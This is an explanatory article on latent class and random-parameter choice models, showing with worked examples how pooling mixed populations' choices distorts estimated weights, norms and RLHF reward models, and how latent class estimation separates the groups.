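# Recovering Different Groups' Norms from Pooled Behaviour with Latent Class and Random-Parameter Choice Models

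## What are these models, and what does it mean to recover a norm from behaviour?

Latent class models and random-parameter models are statistical models of choice for populations whose members want different things. Both use records of what people picked to estimate how those people differ, without labels assigned in advance. Econometricians and marketing researchers developed them as extensions of the simpler logit model, which assumes that everyone gives the same weight to the same features. AI developers also use the logit, usually under another name, to turn human judgements into a score for training language models.

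An online experiment in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) illustrates the differences at issue. Participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Each started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions told them the rule was to wait at the light until it turned green, but also explained that jumping the light earned more. Participants were alone and anonymous, and breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody. Even so, 57.8% of those who had first answered questions about the payoffs waited, which cost them about half their money.

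That rate covers people who were following quite different rules. The researchers asked another 158 participants what they would do in five scenarios, which varied the share of other people who disapproved of jumping the light. Some 19% waited in every scenario and 29% in none. Another 30% waited only once enough others disapproved, and the remaining 22% showed no steady pattern. (With a sample this small, each figure could easily be six or seven points out.)

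Gächter and colleagues could sort people because they asked each person the same question five times while varying the relevant condition. An analyst usually has much less information, often just a log of who did what.

### From choices to utilities

Choice data record which option each person picked from a set. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants imagined training a future personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share on their behalf. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on the same study, there were 203 participants, all in the United States, and they chose from four answers ranging from "always share" to "never share". Few requests got the same answer from everyone. Individuals' answers also varied with context, and someone might let one app have their location but refuse it to another. The researchers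 had deliberately primed participants to think about privacy, so the answers may be more guarded than everyday behaviour.

A random utility model supposes that every option has some utility for the person choosing, that the person takes the option with the highest utility, and that the analyst sees only part of what goes into it. For an option A:

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

V(A), the part the analyst models, is usually a weighted sum of the option's features, V(A) = β₁x₁(A) + β₂x₂(A) + …, where x₁(A) is the amount of the first feature that option A has, and the utility weight β₁ is how much one unit of that feature raises or lowers utility. The term ε(A) covers everything else, such as unrecorded features, passing moods and accidental choices.

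The person picks A over B when U(A) is larger than U(B), which is the same as saying that ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than V(A) − V(B). To get a probability out of this, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the ε terms. The usual assumption is that they are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, and so the probability of picking A is

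P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

where exp is the exponential function. This is the two-option logit model. If the two options have equal modelled utility, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A takes it to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%, which gives the S-shaped curve. With more than two options, the probability of A is exp(V(A)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. Gaussian noise in place of Gumbel noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes.

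Suppose an assistant offers to save a user time if they share their location. Each minute saved adds 0.2 units of utility for the user, sharing their location subtracts 2, and refusing has a utility of 0. If the offer saves 10 minutes, the user is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If it saves 20 minutes, accepting has a utility of 2, and the user accepts 88% of the time.

The units in this example are arbitrary. Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model* that the data determine only the product of each weight and a scale number, which measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher modelled utility. Doubling the weights and halving the scale leaves every probability unchanged, so analysts normally set the scale to 1. The ratio between two weights doesn't depend on the scale, so the user above would still trade their location for 10 minutes. But a large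 weight on its own may mean that someone cares a great deal, or only that they choose very consistently.

The ε term can also be read in two ways. Daniel McFadden, the economist who developed the model, recalls in Access Magazine that he began with a population of people with varied tastes, whose self-interest leads them to different options. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, start instead from a single decision maker who acts differently on different occasions in the same situation. The formula is the same either way. A waiting rate of 58% fits a crowd in which each person waits 58% of the time as well as it fits one in which 58% always wait and the rest never do. Only repeated choices by the same people can distinguish the two. Gächter and colleagues cite a related experiment in which the same people did a rule-following task twice,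 a month apart. The overall rates were 60.8% and 62.2%, and individuals' tendencies to follow the rule were stable, which suggests that a good part of the variation lies between people.

### The same formula in reward learning

Developers who train a language model on human feedback show annotators a prompt and two responses, and the annotators mark the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Call the score of response y to prompt x r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response z is

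P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, z))))

This is the two-option logit with r(x, y) in place of V(A) and r(x, z) in place of V(B). Zeng and colleagues derive it from Gumbel noise by the steps above, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) introduces it to economists as a binary logit.

The fitting procedure is also the same. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard practice as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This is done by minimising the average of −log P over all the comparisons, just as an econometrician would to estimate a logit. The model for choice among several options carries over too. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) applies McFadden's formula for such choices to language-model training, with utility as the reward.

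In practice, an econometrician's V typically has a handful of weights on named attributes, such as price or travel time, while a reward model is usually a large neural network whose parameters mean nothing individually. So a researcher can read what an annotator cares about directly from the weights in V, but has to probe a reward model to find out.

### Preferences, limits and norms

In this setting, a preference is the rate at which a user trades one thing for another, such as giving up their location in exchange for 10 minutes. The analyst calculates this rate by dividing one weight by another. Choice data are direct evidence of it if the offers vary enough to show where people switch.

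A behavioural limit is something a person refuses, or accepts only for a very large gain. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, describe rigid moral rules as categorical obligations and prohibitions that hold even where judging case by case might turn out better. A logit model has only weights, but a large enough negative weight acts much like a categorical prohibition. If sharing a location lowers a second user's utility by 20 units instead of 2, that user accepts an offer of 20 minutes about once in nine million times. Choices are therefore also direct evidence of limits, but only up to the largest offer made. If no offer exceeded 20 minutes, the data cannot distinguish this user from one who would refuse any offer. An answer of "never share" does not settle this either if no specific offer was mentioned.

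Social norms are harder to recover from choice data because they consist partly of beliefs, which the data do not contain. In Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*, norms are rules that people prefer to follow depending on what they expect others to do and what they believe others think they ought to do. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry, this conditional preference has to be combined with a belief that other people will conform.

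In the traffic light experiment, separate groups of participants, who had never done the task, guessed how others saw it and how others behaved. Nine in ten thought that most people would call jumping the light inappropriate, and the median guess was that 60% would wait. With expectations like these, someone motivated by duty and someone motivated by what others expect will both wait, so no model fitted to their choices in the basic task could separate them, however many classes it had.

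Evidence from outside the basic task did separate them. The average rate of waiting rose from 35% when almost nobody disapproved of jumping the light to 56% when almost everybody did. In another experiment, participants could see other people's circles moving on their screen. About 77% waited when they repeated the task alone, compared with 55% when they watched six others all jump the light.

An analyst with data like these can add the number of rule-breaking peers as a feature and estimate its utility weight. This brings a choice model closer to norms, but the weight doesn't isolate one kind of expectation. In a follow-up with 490 new participants, seeing others break the rule also made breaking it seem less inappropriate, so the weight probably mixes what people expect others to do with what they think others approve of. Recovering a norm from behaviour therefore starts with estimating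 weights and limits, but calling the result a social norm requires further evidence about expectations.

### Three ways to treat differences between people

The simplest approach, pooled estimation, ignores differences between people. It fits a single set of utility weights to everyone's choices and leaves the remaining variation to the ε term. It needs the least data and can predict overall shares well, but it is less clear what the weights describe. Rawat warns that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not yield a neutral "human preference", and that the score depends on how the developers sampled and combined the judgements.

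A latent class model divides people into a few unobserved classes. Each class has its own utility weights and a class share, the estimated fraction of the population that belongs to it. The probability of a choice is the average of the classes' logit probabilities, weighted by those shares. Suppose half the assistant's users lose 2 units by sharing their location and half lose 20. At an offer of 20 minutes, the first half accept 88% of the time and the second half almost never, so 44% of offers succeed overall. The analyst sees only the choices and has to estimate the weights and shares together. The model then uses each person's choices to calculate the probability that they belong to each class.

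A random-parameter model, or mixed logit, has no groups and lets the weights vary continuously from person to person. The analyst picks a family of distributions, often the normal, and estimates its centre and spread. The choice probability is again an average of logit probabilities, but over the whole distribution of weights. This average is an integral that rarely has an exact formula, so computers approximate it by simulation. An analyst might estimate, for example, that sharing a location lowers an option's utility by 8 units for a typical person and by between 2 and 14 units for most people.

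The second and third approaches are closely related. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) define mixed logit to include latent class models as the special case in which the weights take only a finite number of values. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. As they acknowledge, the proof does not show which distribution to use or how many terms a good approximation needs. A model can also match the choice probabilities without its classes corresponding to real groups of people.

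### A short history

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version of the paired-comparison formula in 1952, before it was used in economics. McFadden began thinking about discrete choices in the mid-1960s, drawing on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. He circulated *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) as a Berkeley working paper two years before its publication.

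McFadden tested choice modelling on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. In 1973 the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of journeys to work. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a choice model and predicted 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden has since written that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus. These errors largely cancelled out in the total, so a good overall prediction does not prove that a model correctly describes how people choose.

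Models with varying weights followed. McFadden and Train credit mixed logit, the continuous version, to two 1980 papers, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. It is therefore older than the best-known latent class work in marketing, Kamakura and Russell's *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure* (1989). Kamakura and Russell divided a market into segments that differed in brand preferences and price sensitivity, and used the model to study how national brands competed with shops' own labels in one product category. In their own paper, McFadden and Train added the approximation theorem, practical methods for estimation by simulation, a test for whether a model needs varying weights, and an application to the demand for alternative vehicles.

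In machine learning, Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that comparisons could train an agent without a hand-written reward function, and the method became the main way of aligning language models. Rawat traces a line from McFadden's logit, through models of decisions made over time, to direct preference optimisation, a 2023 technique that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Economists' writing on the connection is recent, and much of it is still in working papers. The standard machine learning methods use the logit but not the later work on varying weights. They fit one score to all annotators' comparisons together, which is pooled estimation.

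## What goes wrong when one model is fitted to a mixed population?

A pooled logit can match every acceptance rate in a data set and still describe everyone in it incorrectly, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an assistant offers to open a user's private messages so that it can do a task better. Accepting has a modelled utility of b − w, where b is the benefit to the user and w is the disutility of having the messages opened. Refusing has a utility of 0. For 70% of users, group A, w is 0.5, and for the other 30%, group B, it is 6. Both groups give the benefit a weight of 1 and choose equally consistently. A user's threshold is the benefit at which they accept half the time, which is 0.5 in group A and 6 in group B.

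The analyst knows nothing about the groups and has only the overall acceptance rates at two offers, b = 2 and b = 4. At b = 2, the logit formula gives an acceptance rate of 81.8% in group A and 1.8% in group B. At b = 4, the rates are 97.1% and 11.9%. The overall rates are therefore

b = 2: 0.7 × 81.8% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 57.8%

b = 4: 0.7 × 97.1% + 0.3 × 11.9% = 71.5%

The pooled model says that accepting has utility βb − c, where β is the benefit weight and c is a constant. In a logit, this utility equals the log-odds of acceptance, ln(P/(1 − P)), so each rate gives one equation:

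2β − c = ln(0.5777/0.4223) = 0.313

4β − c = ln(0.7152/0.2848) = 0.921

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2β = 0.608. So β is 0.30, c is 0.29, and the threshold, c/β, is 0.97.

The fit is exact, but the estimated benefit weight is less than a third of any user's true weight, and no user has the estimated threshold of 0.97. That estimate is also below both the mean threshold, which is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.15, and the offer that half the population would accept, which is about 1.40.

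### Why the weights shrink

The pooled model has nowhere to put the difference in w except the noise term. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, worked out what follows from this, and Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces the argument for the logit. A logit fixes the variance of its noise at about 3.29. If the analyst leaves out something that affects choices, its variation joins the noise. The model can't make its noise larger, so the fitting procedure makes all the weights smaller instead. When the omitted factor is unrelated to the features in the model and adds a variance of s² to utility, the weights shrink by a factor of roughly

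λ = 1 / √(1 + s²/3.29)

In the example, the omitted factor is w, whose variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 5.5² = 6.35. That gives a λ of 0.58, well above the fitted weight of 0.30. The gap arises because the formula assumes that the enlarged noise keeps its logistic shape, whereas here it has two humps, one around each group's threshold. Offers of 2 and 4 fall between the humps, where few users are close to undecided and acceptance responds slowly to the benefit. The estimates therefore depend partly on which offers are tested. If the analyst had tested offers of 0 and 8 on the same users, the pooled weight would have been 0.54 and the threshold 1.90.

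Cramer checked the formula by simulation, with samples of 3,000 and two variables that each had a true weight of 1. Leaving out a normally distributed variable cut the average estimate for the other one to 0.66, close to the 0.70 that the formula predicts. When the omitted variable split the sample into two equal groups, the estimate fell to 0.61, the largest departure from the formula among the distributions Cramer tried. The rest came within about 5%. Pooling two distinct groups can therefore shrink an estimate more than the formula predicts, and the groups in the messages example are further apart than Cramer's.

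A larger sample makes the estimated weight more precise but doesn't correct it, because a mixture of logits is not a logit. In a logit, each extra unit of benefit raises the log-odds by the same amount. In the example, the overall log-odds rise by 0.67 per unit of benefit between offers of 0 and 2, 0.30 between 2 and 4, 0.40 between 4 and 6, and 0.79 between 6 and 8, so no single weight can reproduce them.

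The fitted weights also don't always shrink towards zero. If the developers had offered more to reluctant users, so that group A saw only offers of 2 and group B only offers of 4, acceptance would have dropped from 82% to 12% as the benefit doubled. The fitted benefit weight would then have been −1.75. Omitting a taboo penalty, a fixed loss when an option trades something sacred for something ordinary, can inflate the remaining weights.

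### Predictions at other stakes

The pooled estimates do most damage when someone uses them to predict behaviour at offers outside the original range.

| Benefit b | Group A accepts | Group B accepts | Actual overall rate | Pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 0.2% | 26.5% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 1.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 11.9% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 26.9% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
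| 8 | 99.9% | 88.1% | 96.4% | 89.4% |

An analyst who checked the model with new data at b = 5 would find its prediction accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. At b = 0, however, it predicts that 43% of users will let the assistant read their messages for nothing, when only 27% would. At b = 8 it predicts about three times as many refusals as would occur. Even at the offers where it fits perfectly, it gives a group B user a 58% chance of accepting, when the true chance is less than 2%.

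### When pooling does no harm

These problems may not matter when the goal is to estimate a variable's average effect, meaning the average change in the probability of a "yes" when the variable rises slightly. In Cramer's simulations, the weight fell by a third but the average effect stayed at 0.129. The split into two equal groups also preserved it. Smaller weights pull the predicted probabilities towards 50%, where the S-shaped curve is steepest, and this roughly cancels the shrinkage. Cramer credits Wooldridge with a proof that this holds for the probit, the model with Gaussian noise, when the omitted variable is also normally distributed. The evidence for the logit comes only from the simulations.

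Cramer adds that the relative sizes of the weights are preserved, as is the ranking of cases by predicted probability, which marketing and finance departments use to pick out likely prospects. So a pooled model is usually good enough for estimating a total or listing the most likely buyers, as long as the predictions stay within the range of the data. In the messages example, the pooled model correctly predicts that raising the offer from 2 to 4 adds 14 points to overall acceptance.

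But in these simulations people differ only in something the model leaves out. If they differ in their weights, say because half care mainly about saving time and half mainly about privacy, the ratio between the pooled weights may describe neither half. An average effect is also little use to a developer who needs to know whether some users have a behavioural limit, since the average can be right even when the model doesn't represent the limit.

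### Patterns that no individual shows

Pooling can create apparent effects as well as blur real ones. Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch (2000), in *Unobserved heterogeneity as an alternative explanation for "reversal" effects in behavioral research*, examined experiments that randomly assign each participant to one condition and then compare the averages. They showed that an aggregate pattern can support a theory even when the pattern holds for few or none of the participants. One such pattern is the crossover interaction, in which one factor shifts behaviour in opposite directions depending on a second factor. Researchers often treat it as strong evidence that the second factor changes how people respond to the first.

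In the messages example, the same change can lower the overall acceptance rate at one value of b and raise it at another. Suppose the developers add a log that lists every message the assistant opens. Group A users find it a nuisance, which lowers their utility from accepting by 1 unit, while group B users find it reassuring, which raises theirs by 1. At b = 2, the log lowers acceptance in group A from 82% to 62% and raises it in group B from 2% to 5%, so the overall rate falls from 58% to 45%. At b = 6, nearly everyone in group A accepts with or without the log, but acceptance in group B rises from 50% to 73%, so the overall rate rises from 85% to 91%.

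Each user in the example likes or dislikes the log to the same degree at every offer. The size of the benefit only changes which group is close enough to its threshold for the log to make a visible difference. An experimenter would see the log deter people when the benefit was small and attract them when it was large, and might well wrongly conclude that people want oversight once the stakes are high. Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake, because it gives every condition the same mixture of users.

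Hutchinson and colleagues found the same problem with certain context effects, where the options on offer seem to change how people value them. Suppose 60 of 100 users let the assistant open their messages and 40 refuse. The developers then add the option of showing it only the senders' names, and 30 of the refusers take it. The ratio of full access to refusal rises from 1.5 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about either. A single logit model keeps that ratio fixed when an option is added, so an analyst who trusted it would look for a psychological explanation for the change.

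Pooling can also bias comparisons between theories of learning. Economists who study repeated games often compare reinforcement learning, in which players repeat whatever has paid off for them, with belief learning, in which players form expectations about their opponents. *Theories of learning in games and heterogeneity bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that when players differ, pooled estimation can be severely biased in favour of reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that someone's past choices are evidence of what kind of person they are. If the assistant in the example makes the b = 2 offer twice, users who accepted the first offer accept the second 81% of the time, compared with 26% for users who refused the first. None of these users has learned anything or formed a habit, but a pooled model with "accepted last time" as a feature would give it a large weight.

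Hutchinson and colleagues list diagnostic statistics and latent class models among the ways to rule out such explanations. If these methods fail to rule them out, Hutchinson and colleagues see a serious problem for any theory that assumes one principle works for everyone apart from random error. Their diagnostics can expose this weakness, but researchers still have to find out what divides the groups.

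### What a pooled reward model ranks by

Training a reward model on many people's comparisons raises the same problem, and there is an exact result about the reward model this produces. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity and the instructions they were following both count as hidden context.

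They prove that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another option from the set. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every option its own score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. Fitting the model means adjusting each option's score until the loss stops falling. At that point, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so an option that wins more often than another must end up with the higher score. The equality between predicted and actual win rates is older than Bradley and Terry's paper, and the survey traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

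With only two options, the Borda count amounts to a vote. At b = 2, opening the messages beats refusing in 57.8% of choices, so a pooled reward model scores it higher. But group A users gain 1.5 units from it and group B users lose 4, which makes the average utility 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.15. If group B's cost were 60 instead of 6, the average would fall to −16.35, while opening would still win 57.2% of choices. (These averages assume that a unit of utility means the same for every user, which choice data cannot establish.)

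It is tempting to conclude that preference learning just follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a case with three options in which it doesn't. Call the options X, Y and Z, and suppose annotators fall into three groups with these utilities:

| Option | 60% of annotators | 30% | 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
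| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X beats Y in 60% of comparisons and Z in 60%, while Y beats Z in 90%. With each option's comparison against itself counted as half a win, X has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 and Y has (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The reward model therefore ranks Y above X because Y beats Z so often, even though X has more than twice Y's average utility and a majority prefers X to each of the others. The fitted score for Y is 0.15 higher than for X, so the model predicts that Y wins 54% of their direct comparisons, when it actually wins 40%.

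The winner also depends on decisions that look purely technical. X wins if Z is left out of the set. X also wins if two paraphrases of it are added, because Y is then compared with three versions of X. The survey describes this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular hazard for language models, which readily produce many versions of one answer. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the set, but this solves the problem only relative to the chosen measure of similarity. Many developers also replace annotators' split judgements with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks options by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which again puts X first.

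Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count replaces each annotator's utility for an option with its percentile among all the options, as that annotator sees them, and then averages the percentiles. This discards how much better or worse one option is than another. A response that someone finds slightly worse than the alternatives and one that would ruin them can both end up at the bottom of that person's list. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but greatly harms the rest.

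The compression can also be useful because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. According to the survey, the Borda rule tends to favour widely acceptable responses over polarising ones, which critics say rewards blandness.

The reward model does rank the options by average utility if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. Ordinary noise may come close to this, but disagreement about behavioural limits doesn't, because it concentrates on particular options, such as opening private messages, and hardly affects the others.

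Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that annotation projects may oversample long or controversial responses and may send different pairs to different pools of annotators, both of which alter the implied voting rule. A real reward model also cannot score each response independently, because it uses one set of parameters for all of them. Ge and colleagues proved that, even when every annotator prefers response A to response B, a linear reward model can score B higher because other comparisons dominate the fit. Rawat notes that direct preference optimisation does not solve this problem, since it drops the separate reward model without specifying whose preferences should count. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result of pooling as a utility function for a "mythical" user and show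 that anonymous comparisons may not contain enough information to maximise average utility.

### The incentive to misreport

If a reward model works like an election, annotators have a reason to vote tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a familiar weakness of the Borda count. In the case above, the 60% who love X care little about Y and Z, but honestly rank Y above Z. If a little over a sixth of them claim to prefer Z to Y, then Y wins fewer than 80% of its comparisons with Z instead of 90%, and X takes first place. A single annotator among thousands has little influence, so the risk comes mainly from coordinated groups or small pools of annotators.

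A training procedure is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by answering as though they had different preferences, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also define a weaker version that allows gains up to a small limit. They propose a method, the Median-of-MLEs, that approximately satisfies it. A median is a natural choice because an exaggerated answer moves it much less than it moves a mean.

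Pooling does not always reward dishonesty. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two options at a time. If annotators answer without noise and each supplies the same share of the labels on every question, pooled training has the same expected effect as picking one annotator at random and doing what that person wants. Annotators then gain nothing by lying, because their answers matter only if they are picked. With only two options, they also cannot promote a third one tactically, as the supporters of X did with Z. Real annotators are noisy and label different questions, so this is a limiting case, but it suggests that the incentive to lie comes from the details of the procedure and not from pooling itself.

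### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy that changes the reward model's output. In distributional preference learning, the model gives each response a distribution of scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that response y beats response z becomes

P(y over z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(z)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread stands for disagreement caused by hidden context. It is not uncertainty from a shortage of data, so it need not vanish as the data grow.

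The first test used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. Above 0.8, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average was still the number. Under the Borda count, an option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons and one just above wins about 45%, although their average utilities are almost the same. As expected from these win rates, ordinary preference learning produced scores that rose with the option's number up to 0.8 and then fell sharply. The distributional version produced a wide spread of scores above 0.8, where the hidden factor affected utility.

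The main experiment used a public data set from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The standard was meant to be the hidden context, but the models could at first infer it from the prompt, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of provocative prompts. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

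A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs (47 of 187). The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness, though the harmlessness model's accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers compared responses by their mean scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The rate for the ten-score version fell to 13.4% (25 of 187) when they ranked each response by the bottom 1% point of its distribution, which penalises disagreement. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

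The method also detected the mixture. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. For the version with a mean and a spread, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell describes detection as the method's main use, since developers can use a wide spread to decide where to look more closely at their data.

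The experiment is indirect evidence about groups of people. The researchers created the conflict by mixing two sets of instructions, and they tested the reward models without training a chatbot on them. The cautious scoring worked because the dissenting judgements happened to be the ones about harm. In the messages example, it would make the assistant refuse at b = 2 and so protect group B, but it would also reject any other response that a small minority strongly disliked, for good reasons or bad. The formula also treats the scores of two responses as independent draws, so it can represent disagreement about opening private messages and about sharing a location, but not whether the same people object to both.

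## How does a latent class model separate the groups?

When the data record who made each choice, a latent class model can identify separate groups by finding which choices tend to come from the same people. It can therefore show whether the same people object to different things, which distributional preference learning cannot do.

### Multiplying before averaging

If an analyst knew which class a person belonged to, it would be easy to calculate the probability of everything that person did. The logit formula, with that class's utility weights, gives a probability for each choice, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sequence. Since the analyst doesn't know the class, the model averages the products over all the classes, weighting each one by its class share. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, give a formula for the probability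 of person n's choices that in simpler notation is

L(n) = Σ s(c) × P(n, 1 | c) × P(n, 2 | c) × … × P(n, T | c)

where the sum runs over the classes, s(c) is the share of class c, and P(n, t | c) is the probability that a member of class c would make the choice that person n made on occasion t. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of L(n) over everyone in it. The analyst estimates the shares and weights by maximum likelihood, usually working with the logarithm, or log-likelihood.

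In the messages example, 70% of users (group A) lose 0.5 units of utility when the assistant opens their messages, and 30% (group B) lose 6. Suppose the developers now make every user both offers, b = 2 and b = 4. A group A user refuses the first with a probability of 18.2% and the second with a probability of 2.9%, and so refuses both only 0.5% of the time. For a group B user the probabilities are 98.2% and 88.1%, which makes 86.5% for both. Among all users, the proportion who refuse twice is therefore

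0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 86.5% = 26.3%

The pooled model reproduces the overall refusal rates of 42.2% and 28.5% exactly. But it treats the two answers as unrelated, so it predicts that only 42.2% × 28.5% = 12.0% of users will refuse twice.

| Answers at b = 2 and b = 4 | Group A | Group B | All users | Pooled prediction | Probability of being in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0.5% | 86.5% | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.986 |
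| Refuse, then accept | 17.7% | 11.7% | 15.9% | 30.2% | 0.221 |
| Accept, then refuse | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 16.5% | 0.221 |
| Accept both | 79.4% | 0.2% | 55.6% | 41.3% | 0.001 |

Far more users give the same answer twice than the pooled model predicts, which is strong evidence that there are groups. If 100 users answered in exactly the proportions in the "all users" column, their answers would be about six billion times more probable under the two-group model than under the pooled one.

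The signal disappears if the analyst averages before multiplying. Averaging over the groups at each offer gives 42.2% and 28.5%, and multiplying those gives 12.0% again. This amounts to assigning each user to a group afresh before every question. Boxall and Adamowicz (1999), in *Understanding Heterogeneous Preferences in Random Utility Models*, averaged first. They surveyed 620 visitors to wilderness parks in Canada, gave each of them eight hypothetical choices between parks, and treated a person's eight answers as independent. Their model could still find classes because it also used what respondents had said about their motives.

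Multiplying first assumes that a person's choices are independent once the class is known. Greene and Hensher, who asked 274 New Zealand drivers to choose between roads 16 times each, say this assumption may be a strong one for a long series of survey questions. Someone might get tired, or stick to an earlier answer to be consistent. In the model, only class membership could account for the resulting similarity between answers.

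Two answers per user are also too few to fit the model, though they can show that users differ. The four patterns in the table provide three independent proportions, while a two-class model has five unknowns: a benefit weight and a constant for each class, and one class share.

### Membership probabilities

Once the analyst has estimates of the shares and weights, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person belongs to a particular class. It is the class's contribution to L(n), divided by L(n) itself:

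h(n, c) = s(c) × P(n, 1 | c) × … × P(n, T | c) / L(n)

Before a user answers anything, the probability that they are in group B is 0.3, the class share. It rises to 0.70 after a refusal at b = 2 alone, and to 0.3 × 86.5% / 26.3% = 0.986 if the user refuses both offers. If the user accepts both, it falls to about 0.001. If they accept only one, it is 0.221 whichever offer they accepted, because both groups give the benefit the same weight and so only the number of acceptances helps to tell the groups apart.

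These probabilities help predict what individuals will do. At b = 5, the pooled model gives every user a 77% chance of accepting. For someone who has refused at b = 2 and b = 4, the latent class model weights the two groups' acceptance rates by 0.014 and 0.986, which gives 28%.

Putting each person in their most probable class can distort the class sizes. In the example, it would place everyone who gave mixed answers in group A and shrink group B from 30% of users to 26.3%. Boxall and Adamowicz assigned people this way, using probabilities based only on motives and typical trip length, and one of their four classes ended up with 0.8% of the sample, or about five people. Brown, Dickinson and Paskewitz (2016), in *Partially observable latent class analysis (POLCA)*, point out that someone who turns down every proposal in nine questions might have accepted one in a tenth, so an analyst can classify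 even a constant refuser only with some probability.

### Fitting the model by expectation-maximisation

Membership probabilities depend on the weights and shares, but the analyst needs to know who belongs where to estimate the weights. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977 as a way of handling missing data, gets around this by alternating between the two. Here the missing data are people's classes. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, sets out the procedure for a latent class logit:

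1. Choose the number of classes and give each one a starting share and starting weights. Train used equal shares, split the sample into as many parts as there were classes, and fitted an ordinary logit to each part. These parts are not guesses at the classes. They just provide starting weights that differ.
2. Calculate every person's membership probabilities from the current shares and weights, using Bayes' rule. This is the expectation step.
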